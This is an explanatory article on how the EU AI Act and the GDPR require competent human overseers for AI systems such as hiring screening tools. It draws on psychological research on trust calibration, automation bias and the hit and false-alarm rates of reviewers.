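# Can workers judge whether an AI system is trustworthy? The competence the EU AI Act asks for

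## What the AI Act requires of employers and of the people who oversee AI

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the Council adopted it in June 2024. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. The Act bans a few practices, sets strict requirements for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and sets light ones for most other AI. In the sensitive uses, much of the protection depends on workers at the bank, hospital or other employer, who have to watch the system, notice when it goes wrong and step in.

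*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act when it came into force on 27 July 2026. It softened the general rule on what staff should know about AI. It also postponed the stricter rule for people who oversee high-risk systems, but did not change that rule's wording. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the international law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the changes marked up in the text of the Act.

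Most of the duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, for anything other than private purposes. Suppose a mid-sized logistics company buys a tool that reads job applications and accepts or rejects each one, and assigns a recruiter to oversee it. The software firm that sells the tool is the provider, and the logistics company is the deployer. The recruiter is an overseer, one of the "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned" under Article 14, and is neither a provider nor a deployer.

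Under Article 25, a deployer that changes the purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties as well as its own. A company may well have done this if its recruiters paste applications into a general chatbot and have it pick the shortlist, even if the company never bought a screening tool.

An AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside conformity check before sale. A system is also high-risk if it serves a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as filtering job applications or evaluating candidates. Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only do a narrow procedural task. The exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people, meaning that they automatically evaluate people's personal characteristics.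 A tool that scores applicants on their work history and then rejects some of them is profiling them, so the recruiter's tool is high-risk.

### The general duty: AI literacy for everyone who uses AI at work

Article 4 covers every AI system, high-risk or not, and everyone who operates or uses one on an organisation's behalf. At the logistics company, that includes the recruiter, the marketing assistant who drafts posts with a chatbot, and the agency temp who uses a route planner.

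The AI Act calls for AI literacy, which Article 3(56) defines as the skills, knowledge and understanding that let people deploy AI in an informed way and become aware of its opportunities, its risks and the harm it can cause. Recitals, the numbered explanations at the head of an EU law, guide interpretation but create no duties of their own. Recital 20 of the 2024 Act gives examples of literacy, such as knowing which measures to apply while a system is in use and knowing suitable ways to interpret its output. For people subject to decisions taken with AI, literacy includes understanding how those decisions will affect them.

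The AI literacy duty changed on 27 July 2026. The original version, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 4 AI literacy* (2024), required providers and deployers to "take measures to ensure, to their best extent ...". They must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". Under a sentence added to the text, they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The rest of the duty is unchanged. It covers employees and others who work with AI on the organisation's behalf, and the measures must take account of these people's knowledge, experience, education and training, the context of use, and the persons on whom the organisation will use the system.

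The old wording already imposed only a duty of effort, since companies had to act "to their best extent", but that effort had to aim at a sufficient level of AI literacy. An authority could therefore argue that a twenty-minute video had left recruiters short of that level and that the company could have done better. Under the new wording, the authority has little basis for objecting to how much staff learned. A company that does nothing is still in breach, but one that runs a plausible course from which its recruiters learn nothing probably is not, at least under Article 4.

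Recital 8 of the amendment gives the legislators' three reasons for weakening the duty. First, stakeholders had reported that a strict obligation to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy would not suit every type of provider and deployer. Second, data showed an extra compliance burden, especially for smaller firms. Third, literacy should be a strategic priority for organisations regardless of legal obligations and sanctions. The first two reasons are coherent, although the recital does not identify the data or quantify the burden. The third is an odd reason to loosen a rule. The old duty would have added little burden for firms that already treated literacy as a priority, and it is hard to see why a weaker one would change the minds of those that did not.

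The amended Article 4 moves part of the work to public bodies. The Commission and the Member States must support organisations' efforts, and the Commission must publish practical examples of compliance. The European Artificial Intelligence Board, a body of Member State representatives that advises on the Act, must adopt recommendations with common objectives.

The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have removed the duty from organisations and left the Commission and the Member States to encourage AI literacy. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, objected in a joint opinion on 20 January 2026. They argued that public promotion of literacy should add to the duty of providers and deployers, not replace it. The final text keeps a duty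 on organisations, but a weaker one than the two bodies wanted to preserve.

### What the design of a high-risk system must make possible

The second set of duties applies only to high-risk systems, and it starts with the provider. Under Article 14(1), the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. *Recital 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) states more broadly that people should be able to oversee how the system functions, ensure that it is used as intended and see that its impacts are addressed over its lifecycle. Oversight under Article 14(2) is aimed at risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Fundamental rights matter in hiring because they include the right not to suffer discrimination.

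Article 14(3) allows two kinds of oversight measures, and a provider may use either or both. The provider can build measures into the product, such as a screen that holds back every rejection until someone confirms it. It can also identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a weekly review of a sample of rejected applications. Both kinds must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use.

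Article 14(4) then lists five things that the system, as delivered, must enable an overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

The first is to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and to monitor its operation, so as to detect and address anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance. The recruiter should know, for example, that the tool handles careers with long gaps badly. She should also be able to notice if it suddenly starts rejecting nearly every applicant for warehouse jobs.

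Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Psychologists who study it usually distinguish two kinds of error: following a machine's wrong advice, and missing a problem because the machine raised no alarm. A recruiter who screens applicants with an AI tool can make both, and the second may be worse, since nobody may ever review an applicant the tool wrongly rejected. The Article describes the bias as a tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on output, and the two are different. A recruiter who confirms forty rejections in ten minutes is relying automatically, even if all forty are right, while one who reads every application carefully but gives the tool's score more weight than its accuracy deserves is over-relying.

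The clause requires only that overseers can "remain aware" of this tendency. If it stood alone, a provider might satisfy it with a warning on the login page. Article 14(1) weighs against that reading because it requires that people can oversee the system effectively, and a warning that changes nobody's behaviour does little to help them do so. Still, the legislators did not require that overseers be able to resist the tendency, and a provider's lawyers could point to that omission.

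Third, the overseer must be able to interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available. If the tool shows a 62 next to a name, the recruiter has to be able to find out whether that is a probability, a rank among this week's applicants or a match with the job description. Fourth, the overseer must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A tool that let the recruiter complain about its decisions in general, but not reverse the rejection of one applicant, would fail this requirement. Finally, the overseer must be able to intervene or to halt the system in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar.

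The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. This two-person rule does not apply to hiring, and EU or national law can lift it for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

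### The deployer's duty to choose competent people

Article 14 concerns only what a system must allow, so a provider can comply fully even if the deployer assigns oversight to a trainee who has never seen the manual. Article 26(2) addresses that gap by requiring deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

The Act does not define competence, training, authority or support. It also sets no hours of instruction, certificate or pass mark, and Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. The meaning of the four terms therefore has to be inferred from the oversight tasks. Competence for the recruiter means being able to do the five things in Article 14(4) with this tool and these applicants. Authority means that she can reverse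 a rejection without asking a manager for permission, and can have the tool switched off. Support is the vaguest term, but it plausibly covers time in the working day, access to the applications themselves, and someone at the provider who answers questions. An employer that gives one recruiter two thousand decisions a week to check has arguably failed on support, however well it trained her.

Other paragraphs of Article 26 give the overseer's work its setting. The deployer must:

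- use the system in line with its instructions for use, the document in which the provider sets out its purpose, accuracy and limits (paragraph 1);
- see that input data under its control is relevant and sufficiently representative (paragraph 4);
- monitor the system and, if it has reason to consider that use in line with the instructions may present a risk, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority and suspend use (paragraph 5);
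- keep the system's automatic logs, where it controls them, for at least six months (paragraph 6);
- tell affected workers and their representatives before it uses such a system at the workplace (paragraph 7).

Paragraph 5 depends most on people, because a company has reason to consider something only if somebody in it has noticed. In the running example, that is the recruiter. Banks and other financial institutions fulfil the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules of financial services law. This does not fulfil their duty under paragraph 2, so a bank still has to find competent overseers for its credit-scoring system.

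Under Article 9(5), the provider must also consider the knowledge, experience, education and training it can expect of the deployer when it reduces the risks of use, and must provide training where appropriate. If a provider assumes an overseer trained in statistics but its customers appoint busy generalists, its measures will not suit the people who oversee the system.

Recital 91 of the 2024 Act ties this second layer to the first. Overseers should have the necessary competence, "in particular an adequate level of AI literacy, training and authority" (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 91 Definition of special responsibilities and obligations for deployers*). The employer must therefore support the marketing assistant's AI literacy, though not to any particular level, while the recruiter must already have adequate literacy as part of her competence before the employer may put her in charge.

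The text gives little support to the argument that the July 2026 amendment released employers from guaranteeing anyone's AI literacy. The new sentence in Article 4 begins with "This obligation", which refers to the obligation in Article 4, and the legislators left Article 26(2) unchanged. An employer has a stronger argument that "adequate level" is not itself a rule, because the phrase comes from a recital and recitals are not binding. But Article 26(2), which is binding, already requires overseers to have the necessary competence. It is difficult to imagine a competent overseer of an AI system who lacks an adequate understanding of AI, so the recital mostly confirms what the article implies.

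### Whether the Act requires an ability to assess trustworthiness

Some writers on the Act claim that it requires workers to be able to judge whether an AI system is trustworthy. Trustworthiness here means how far a system has the qualities that matter for a task, such as accuracy and fairness, whatever anyone believes about it. A trustworthiness assessment is a person's judgement of how trustworthy a system is, based on the signs available to them.

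Article 1 of the AI Act names the uptake of trustworthy AI as a purpose of the law, Article 95 refers to the EU's ethical guidelines for trustworthy AI, and recital 20 mentions trustworthy AI as a goal for innovation. In all three places, "trustworthy" describes the kind of AI the legislators want on the market. None of the provisions on what people must know or be able to do (Articles 3(56), 4, 14 and 26) mentions trustworthiness or an ability to assess it.

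The claim is much more plausible as a reading of what the clauses add up to. Article 14(4)(b) concerns over-reliance, which means relying on a system more than is right given how good it is at the task. To notice that she is over-relying, an overseer therefore needs some idea of how good the system is. She can form that idea from the limitations, anomalies and unexpected performance that clause (a) covers, and clause (d) requires her to be able to act on it in a single case. When the recruiter decides whether to let the rejection of an application stand, she is assessing the system's trustworthiness, even if the law calls it something else.

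The recruiter has to judge whether the tool's output for a particular applicant should stand, and whether a run of odd outputs means that the tool is malfunctioning. This task is narrower than the provider's, and in some ways harder. The provider has to determine whether the tool is fit for the market, through testing, risk management and a conformity assessment. It also has to declare the tool's accuracy in the instructions for use, so the Act does not expect the recruiter to establish that by herself. Fairness is part of her task only indirectly, through the reference to fundamental rights in Article 14(2), and the list of five abilities does not mention it.

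The Act also requires nothing of the recruiter personally. Articles 4 and 26 address organisations, and Article 14 sets requirements for systems, which providers must meet. An overseer who neglects her task breaks no provision of the Act, but her employer may have done so if it chose an unsuitable overseer, trained her poorly or gave her too little time. Self-employed people are an exception, because the definition of a deployer includes natural persons. A freelance headhunter who uses a screening tool therefore has the duties in Article 26 and must be her own competent overseer. The Act leaves in place employment contracts, professional rules and national liability law, which can still hold individual workers responsible. Article 2(11) also lets Member States keep or adopt rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers, and encourage collective agreements that do the same.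 A works agreement could therefore set how much time an overseer gets per decision, which the Act does not.

### When the duties start

Article 4 has applied since 2 February 2025, and its weaker form since 27 July 2026. The duties on high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses and in August 2027 for products. The legislators postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were late, and explained in recital 40 of the amendment that keeping the dates would have raised costs unjustifiably.

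| Duty | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4, AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | in force, with new wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Articles 14 and 26, listed uses such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Older systems may be exempt even after these dates. Under Article 111(2), operators (including deployers) of a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date come under the Act only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. Recital 39 of the amendment adds that once one unit of a type and model has lawfully reached the market, later units of the same type and model share the exemption as long as the design stays the same. If the logistics company's tool went on sale in 2025 and its maker leaves the design unchanged, the company may still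 have no Article 26 duties for it in 2028. Screening software rarely goes years without changes, so the exemption may not last long in practice, but how much change counts as significant is open to dispute. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The amendment also created a gap for machinery, which it moved to the part of Annex I whose products fall almost wholly outside the Act. The Commission must write AI requirements into the separate EU law on machinery by August 2028. These must reflect specified parts of the AI Act, including Article 14 as part of the chapter on system requirements, but not Article 26. For AI safety components in factory machines, the requirement that people can oversee the system is therefore set to carry over, but the AI Act's own rule that the employer must appoint somebody competent no longer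 applies. For other regulated products, Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit duties that overlap with product law, but only those in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so this power does not cover the competence rule in Article 26.

### The fines, and whether a breach of Article 4 carries one

A deployer that breaches Article 26, for instance by assigning oversight to an untrained recruiter, faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a provider whose system does not meet Article 14. For small and medium-sized enterprises and, since the amendment, "small mid-caps" (the next size up), the lower of the two amounts applies. With a turnover of €100 million, a small mid-cap would face a fine of at most €3 million, and a company outside these categories at most €15 million.

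Commercial guides to the Act disagree on whether Article 4 carries such a fine. Under Article 99, it does not for an ordinary employer. Article 99(3) applies the highest fines to the practices prohibited in Article 5. Article 99(4) applies the €15 million tier to a closed list of provisions. Osborne Clarke's text of that list, as amended, includes Article 26 but not Article 4.

Companies can still be penalised for ignoring Article 4, because Article 99(1) obliges Member States to lay down penalties for any infringement of the Act. These may be fines, warnings or non-monetary measures, so whether a company that trains nobody risks a fine, and how large, depends on the country. A company that gives an authority false information in reply to a request, for example about its training records, faces a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover under Article 99(5).

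The July 2026 amendment made the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, the sole supervisor of two kinds of system, with some exceptions: those built on a general-purpose AI model from the same company or group, and those that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. For these systems, the new Article 75c allows fines in the €15 million tier for breaches of any applicable provision of the Act, "including those not listed in Article 99(4)". By that wording, the makers of the big chatbots and their sister companies can face an EU-level fine for breaching Article 4. This does not apply to the logistics company that buys a subscription, because the AI Office supervises deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the same group.

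### What protects applicants until December 2027

Until the AI Act's high-risk rules begin to apply, an employer in the EU must support its recruiters' AI literacy, but the Act does not require it to ensure that the person overseeing its screening tool is competent. The main legal pressure to have a competent human reviewer comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018.

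Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Losing a job opportunity is such an effect, and recital 71 gives online recruitment without any human intervention as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An employer that relies on the contract or on consent must still provide human intervention on request and let the person give their view and contest the decision.

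Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. It applies if the tool sends out rejections by itself, but not if the recruiter decides, so employers have a strong incentive to put a person in the process, or at least to seem to. The Article 29 Working Party, which the European Data Protection Board replaced, addressed token human involvement in guidelines it revised in February 2018. Under the guidelines, human involvement counts only if it is meaningful and the reviewer has both the authority and the competence to change the decision. Article 26(2) of the AI Act later included authority and competence among its four requirements for people who oversee AI.

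In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on credit scores that the German agency SCHUFA computed and banks used to make lending decisions. The Court held that producing a score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it, even though people at the bank formally made the lending decision. In hiring, this reasoning suggests that a recruiter who follows the tool nearly every time may not take the process outside Article 22 of the GDPR merely by clicking "confirm".

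Unlike the coming duty in Article 26 of the AI Act, Article 22 of the GDPR does not require employers to train anybody or describe what a reviewer must understand about the system. Using an incompetent reviewer is not a breach in itself, but the decision then counts as solely automated and is unlawful unless an exception applies. Employers therefore have to guess how much competence is enough, and they risk fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover if they guess wrong. Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR's rules unaffected, so both articles will apply from December 2027. A company whose older, unchanged tool is not covered by Article 26 will still have to comply with Article 22.

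## What it takes to judge whether an AI system can be trusted

The AI Act and the GDPR guidelines both call for competent reviewers, but neither explains how a person reaches a sound judgement about an AI system. Psychologists have studied this for decades, starting with people who supervise automation in aviation, nuclear power and factories. They distinguish several things that people lump together in everyday talk about "trusting AI".

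### Trustworthiness, trust and reliance

Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, distinguish four terms because researchers had often used them interchangeably. The trustworthiness of the logistics company's screening tool is a fact about the tool, whereas its perceived trustworthiness is what the recruiter believes about its accuracy, fairness and other qualities. Trust is her willingness to depend on the tool even though it may fail. Reliance is her behaviour, such as letting a rejection stand without checking it.

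In practice the four often diverge. A recruiter who believes the tool is good may still not trust it, since people differ in how much evidence they need before they depend on a machine. She may trust it but not rely on it when a lot is at stake, such as when hiring a depot manager. She may also rely on a tool she thinks is poor because she has two hundred applications to clear before lunch. An employer therefore learns little about its recruiters' opinions by counting how many rejections they confirm, and it can't predict from a survey of those opinions what they will do when they are rushed. Some surveys also mix the concepts together. Schlicker and colleagues point out that a widely used questionnaire on trust in automation asks about the system's integrity, trust and familiarity, although people can trust a system they have never used.

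The goal is usually called calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches the system's actual trustworthiness. Researchers have used the term for at least three things: an accurate belief about the system, a level of trust that fits a characteristic such as accuracy, and correct behaviour, where people accept right outputs and reject wrong ones. Schlicker and colleagues doubt that a level of trust can fit a characteristic, because it is unclear what level would correspond to, say, 92% accuracy.

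For oversight, the gap between accurate belief and correct behaviour matters more than the terminology. Suppose the recruiter knows that the tool gets 92 decisions in 100 right. She may still have no idea which eight are wrong. If she lets every decision stand, she will be right 92% of the time but will protect no applicant from the tool's errors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a 2026 review of how researchers measure these concepts, classes this as mere compliance, because appropriate reliance requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice. The recruiter has to judge both the tool in general and its decision on each applicant, and being good at the first does not guarantee being good at the second.

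### How people infer a system's qualities from cues

Nobody can observe a tool's accuracy directly. Even the provider can test it only on some applicants, and next month's may be different. The Trustworthiness Assessment Model of Schlicker and colleagues describes how people form a judgement anyway. They adapted it from theories of how people judge one another, chiefly the psychologist David Funder's Realistic Accuracy Model of 1995. People can't see extraversion either, but they infer it from a colourful wardrobe and constant chatter. With an AI system, the evidence might be an accuracy figure in the manual, an odd output, a well-designed screen or a colleague's complaint. Schlicker and colleagues call each such piece of evidence a cue.

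A person's standards determine which cues she looks for. Schlicker and colleagues compare these standards to a list of requirements. She ticks the ones the system meets, crosses out the ones it fails and leaves blank the ones she cannot judge. Requirements differ between people; a novice who would do worse than a diagnostic aid might accept 85% accuracy from it, while an expert might insist on 95%. In this model, the same system can be trustworthy for one person and not for another, and it becomes more trustworthy for someone who lowers her standards.

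That is reasonable for a private user choosing an app, but awkward for an overseer, who acts on behalf of other people. The AI Act sets the risks that oversight must address, so the recruiter may not remove some items from her list. It would help if her employer wrote the list down, because two recruiters who both want the tool to be "fair" may disagree about what fairness is without noticing. Once the list is fixed, whether the tool meets it is a matter of fact.

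Whether her belief about the tool then turns out accurate depends on four things.

A cue is **relevant** if it correlates with the quality being judged. The tool's error rate on warehouse applicants is a relevant cue to its accuracy with them. The provider's famous name is a much weaker cue. A friendly, human-sounding manner may be irrelevant, since a developer can give it to any system, good or bad, yet it tends to raise people's trust.

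The recruiter can use only the information available to her. The provider may know how often the tool fails on applicants with long career gaps but not have published the figure. *The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology* (Calero Valdez, Heine and colleagues, 2024) criticizes the Act for requiring information on accuracy and limitations without specifying how detailed it must be or which methods providers may use to produce it. A worse problem in hiring, which no manual can solve, is that the company seldom finds out how rejected applicants would have done in the job, so almost all the feedback the recruiter gets is about people the tool accepted.

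**Detection.** She must also notice the cue. A warning about untested job types doesn't help if it is behind a link that nobody clicks, and time pressure makes people miss things in plain view.

**Utilisation.** Finally, she has to interpret the cue correctly and give it the right weight. Schlicker and colleagues cite experiments which suggest that lay people give more weight to a handful of personal experiences with a system than to the results of large-scale testing. A system's early errors also count for more than its later ones. If the tool rejects an excellent forklift driver in the recruiter's first week, she may trust it less for months. A colleague who saw no such error in the first week could trust the same tool far more.

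Good performance on one of these cannot make up for the absence of another. Even the most attentive recruiter will misjudge the tool if the only cues she has are irrelevant. Relevance and availability depend mostly on the system and its provider, while detection and utilisation depend on her, so training can improve only the latter two. Schlicker and colleagues distinguish an accurate assessment from a justified one. The recruiter's judgement is justified if she draws the right conclusion from everything she has been able to find out, even if it is wrong because she had no access to the decisive fact. In that case, her employer would not solve the problem by giving her more training.

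Much of the recruiter's evidence about the tool comes from other people. Schlicker and colleagues call the results of somebody else's assessment "secondary cues", such as a certificate, a manual or a manager's enthusiasm. These save time, and few recruiters could test the tool themselves. But each reflects the standards of the person who produced it. The head of human resources may call the tool excellent because it halved the cost per hire, and the recruiter may conclude that it picks good people. A "trustworthy AI" label carries the same danger, since people who see it may assume that somebody has checked whatever matters to them.

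Experiments support several steps of this theoretical model, but Schlicker and colleagues did not test it as a whole, and they leave open how people combine cues into a verdict. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists very similar preconditions for monitoring an AI system. The information must be available, and the overseer must detect it and interpret it correctly. This only weakly corroborates the model, because Markus Langer and Kevin Baum worked on both papers.

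### What else effective oversight needs

A recruiter can judge the tool correctly and still be unable to protect anyone, for instance if the software ignores her corrections. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines effective oversight more broadly. It starts from the idea that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and it considers an overseer effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

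She needs *causal power*, which means that she can change what happens. She lacks it if the stop button doesn't work or if everyone downstream ignores her corrections by default. She needs *epistemic access*, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to see a risk and know what would reduce it. The whole process of reading cues is part of this. She needs *self-control*, the ability to decide on an action and follow it through. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone whose job overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. The recruiter has a similar problem by her three-hundredth application. She also needs *fitting intentions*, which means that she must want to reduce the risks. A racist who oversees a university's admissions system may have the power, knowledge and self-control to override the high rankings of applicants of colour.

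Competence, the central term in Article 26(2), is not on the list. Sterz and colleagues left it out because competence means knowing what to do and being able to do it, which the other conditions already cover. They accept that an incompetent overseer is unlikely to be effective. But a competent overseer may also fail, often for reasons that have nothing to do with her. The table below sorts the main factors in their analysis by source.

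| Condition | From the person | From the job | From the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | training, expertise in the task | enough time to act | ways to override, undo or stop |
| Epistemic access | training, expertise, motivation, alertness | enough time, a chance to form her own view first | explanations, readable inputs and outputs, help in selecting what to review |
| Self-control | conscientiousness, rest, motivation | work that is neither dull nor overwhelming | none listed |
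| Fitting intentions | conscientiousness, motivation | no conflicting role, sensible accountability | none listed |

No condition depends on the person alone. The provider's design choices affect only two of them, so even an excellent product leaves self-control and intentions to the employer. Sterz and colleagues say their sorting needs more empirical research, and it seems too strict in ruling out some influences. For example, a screen that shows one application at a time, with a pause after every fifty, would presumably help the recruiter's self-control.

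The entries on intentions are easy to underrate. Sterz and colleagues describe a human resources manager who must invite only the best candidates and, as overseer, must also prevent unfairness. These roles conflict if the only way to prevent unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper. Knowing that she may have to explain her decisions could make the manager more careful, but if she has to file a report only when she overrules the system, she has a good reason to agree with it. Adding a second overseer may not help either. Gaube and colleagues worked through a hiring case with two designated overseers and found a risk that each would leave the responsibility to the other.

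Sterz and colleagues also compared their conditions with the AI Act. The abilities to override and stop a system correspond to causal power and self-control, and the abilities to understand it and interpret its output correspond to epistemic access. Almost nothing in the Act corresponds to fitting intentions. Its fines give companies a motive to comply, but it does not require an employer to check whether a recruiter's bonus depends on filling posts quickly. Article 14(4) also covers the system's output but not its input. A recruiter who can interpret a score of 62 correctly will still misjudge the applicant if she doesn't know that the tool misread the applicant's employment dates.

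The definition's weakness is the word "sufficient", which Sterz and colleagues keep vague on purpose because a factory robot and a screening tool call for different degrees of knowledge and power. An employer can confirm by inspection that the override button works, but to judge whether its recruiter knows enough, it has to look at which of the screening tool's errors the recruiter catches.

### Hits and false alarms

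In a 2025 paper on human oversight of automated decisions, the European Data Protection Supervisor counts oversight as effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of ambition for oversight. At the lowest, people take over when the system fails. At the second, they detect and correct individual errors. At the highest, which researchers call synergy, people and the system together do better than either would alone. The recruiter's task requires at least the second level.

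Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing error detection with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as deciding whether a faint stimulus was present. An overseer's hit rate is the share of the tool's wrong outputs that she catches, and her false-alarm rate is the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly rejects. Both rates are needed to judge her performance, because a recruiter who reverses every decision has a hit rate of 100%, and one who confirms every decision never raises a false alarm.

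Suppose the tool decides 1,000 applications and gets 80 of them (8%) wrong. The recruiter reviews them all. She corrects half of the errors, which leaves 40, but she also wrongly reverses 10% of the 920 correct decisions, which adds 92. The company ends up with 132 errors, 65% more than if she had not reviewed the decisions.

The general condition is simple. Her review removes errors in proportion to the hit rate times the share of decisions that are wrong. It adds errors in proportion to the false-alarm rate times the share that are correct. She breaks even when the two are equal:

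hit rate × error share = false-alarm rate × correct share

The highest false-alarm rate she can have without adding more errors than she removes is the left side divided by the correct share. With a hit rate of 50% and an error share of 8%, that is 0.50 × 0.08 ÷ 0.92, or about 4.3%. Her actual rate of 10% is more than double this limit. At that rate, even with a perfect hit rate, she would remove 80 errors and add 92 per 1,000 cases.

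In other words, she improves on the tool only if more than half of the decisions she reverses were wrong. In the example, about 30% were. An employer can check this without knowing the tool's error rate, by having someone re-examine a sample of her reversals.

The calculation assumes that every decision is yes or no, so that reversing a wrong decision always produces the right one. Where there are more options, as with a diagnosis or a salary band, the overseer may spot an error and replace it with another, which makes the limit stricter. The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad. If removing an error matters three times as much as avoiding a new one, the limit triples to 13%, and the recruiter's review does more good than harm after all. This may be roughly the case if she reviews only rejections, since a false alarm then leads to an unnecessary interview, while catching a wrong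 rejection gives a suitable applicant a chance at the job. An employer can reasonably accept many false alarms for that reason, but it should decide to do so openly and in advance.

How often the recruiter overrides the tool can't replace the two rates, because the same override rate can lead to very different accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, a 2022 paper on advice from AI, illustrates this with a system that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. They reach 100% accuracy if they override only the wrong outputs, but 33% if they override only correct ones.

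Agreement is just as hard to interpret. When the recruiter confirms a wrong rejection, she may have deferred to the tool or made the same mistake on her own. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes the general point that nobody can infer reliance when a person's initial decision already matches the advice. To detect over-reliance, an employer needs to know what the recruiter would have decided without seeing the tool's answer.

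### Why better tools are harder to oversee

Suppose the provider improves the tool so that it gets only 1% of its decisions wrong. With a hit rate of 50%, the recruiter's limit falls to 0.50 × 0.01 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.5%, which means she may wrongly reverse no more than about one in two hundred correct decisions. If she keeps working as before, then in 1,000 decisions she corrects 5 of the tool's 10 errors and adds 99 new ones. The table also includes a much worse tool, with an error share of 23%. That figure comes from *Beyond AI advice* (2026), whose data covered ten sets of decision problems in which the AI was right 77% of the time.

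| Tool's error share | Errors per 1,000 before review | Errors after review | Highest false-alarm rate she can afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 230 | 192 | 14.9% |
| 8% | 80 | 132 | 4.3% |
| 1% | 10 | 104 | 0.5% |

The same recruiter, with the same hit and false-alarm rates, improves the results of the worst tool but worsens those of the two better ones, because a good tool makes few errors for her to catch and many correct decisions for her to overturn. Correct outputs also far outnumbered wrong ones in the study that supplied the 23%. As a result, having a second person break ties between human and AI gained more by confirming correct outputs than it lost by endorsing wrong ones.

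Intervening only when she is sure would help the recruiter only a little. Signal detection theory separates sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from response bias, which is how much evidence she wants before she acts. Caution changes only the bias, so she reverses fewer right decisions but also catches fewer wrong ones. On the theory's standard assumptions (bell-shaped distributions of evidence, equally wide for right and wrong outputs), a recruiter with the sensitivity in this example does best with the 8% tool if she reverses about 13 decisions in 1,000, of which 8 were wrong and 5 were right. Errors then fall from 80 to 77. With the 1% tool, she does best by leaving practically every decision alone. Caution stops her from doing harm, but for a substantial benefit she has to become better at telling good decisions from bad ones, or get better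 information.

In practice her hit rate may well fall as the tool improves. Sterz and colleagues note that automation bias is especially likely with reliable systems, and that it can even be rational, since attention given to a nearly perfect tool is taken from other work. When nothing goes wrong for long enough, people can develop what psychologists call "learned carelessness". The remaining errors are probably also harder to spot.

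It also becomes harder to measure how well she catches errors. A thousand decisions by the 1% tool contain only ten errors. If she catches five of them, her true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 20% and 80%. Getting a reliable figure from real work alone would take a very long time, which is one argument for adding known errors to the decisions she checks.

A company can still oversee a good tool usefully by changing what the overseer looks at. Suppose a filter picks out 100 of the 8% tool's 1,000 decisions, and these contain 40 of the 80 errors. The error share among them is 40%, so the recruiter reduces the number of errors as long as her false-alarm rate stays below 33%. If she performs as before, she corrects 20 errors and adds 6, and the total falls from 80 to 66. The result depends on the filter, and 40 errors remain among the 900 decisions that nobody reviews. Gaube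 and colleagues also distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which somebody watches aggregate results over days or weeks and has the system retrained or restricted. A weekly chart may show a sudden jump in rejected warehouse applicants that nobody could detect from a single application.

### From the wording of Article 14 to measurements

Counting hits and false alarms requires knowing which decisions were wrong. In hiring, the best substitute for the truth is probably a panel of experienced recruiters who read the applications without seeing the tool's answer, and they will sometimes disagree. Langer and colleagues add that somebody has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can detect unfairness. Even a numerical standard may leave room for judgment. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes a provider that publishes a threshold for unfair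 selection rates, and notes that the overseer or her supervisor will often still have to decide whether a result beyond the threshold is unfair.

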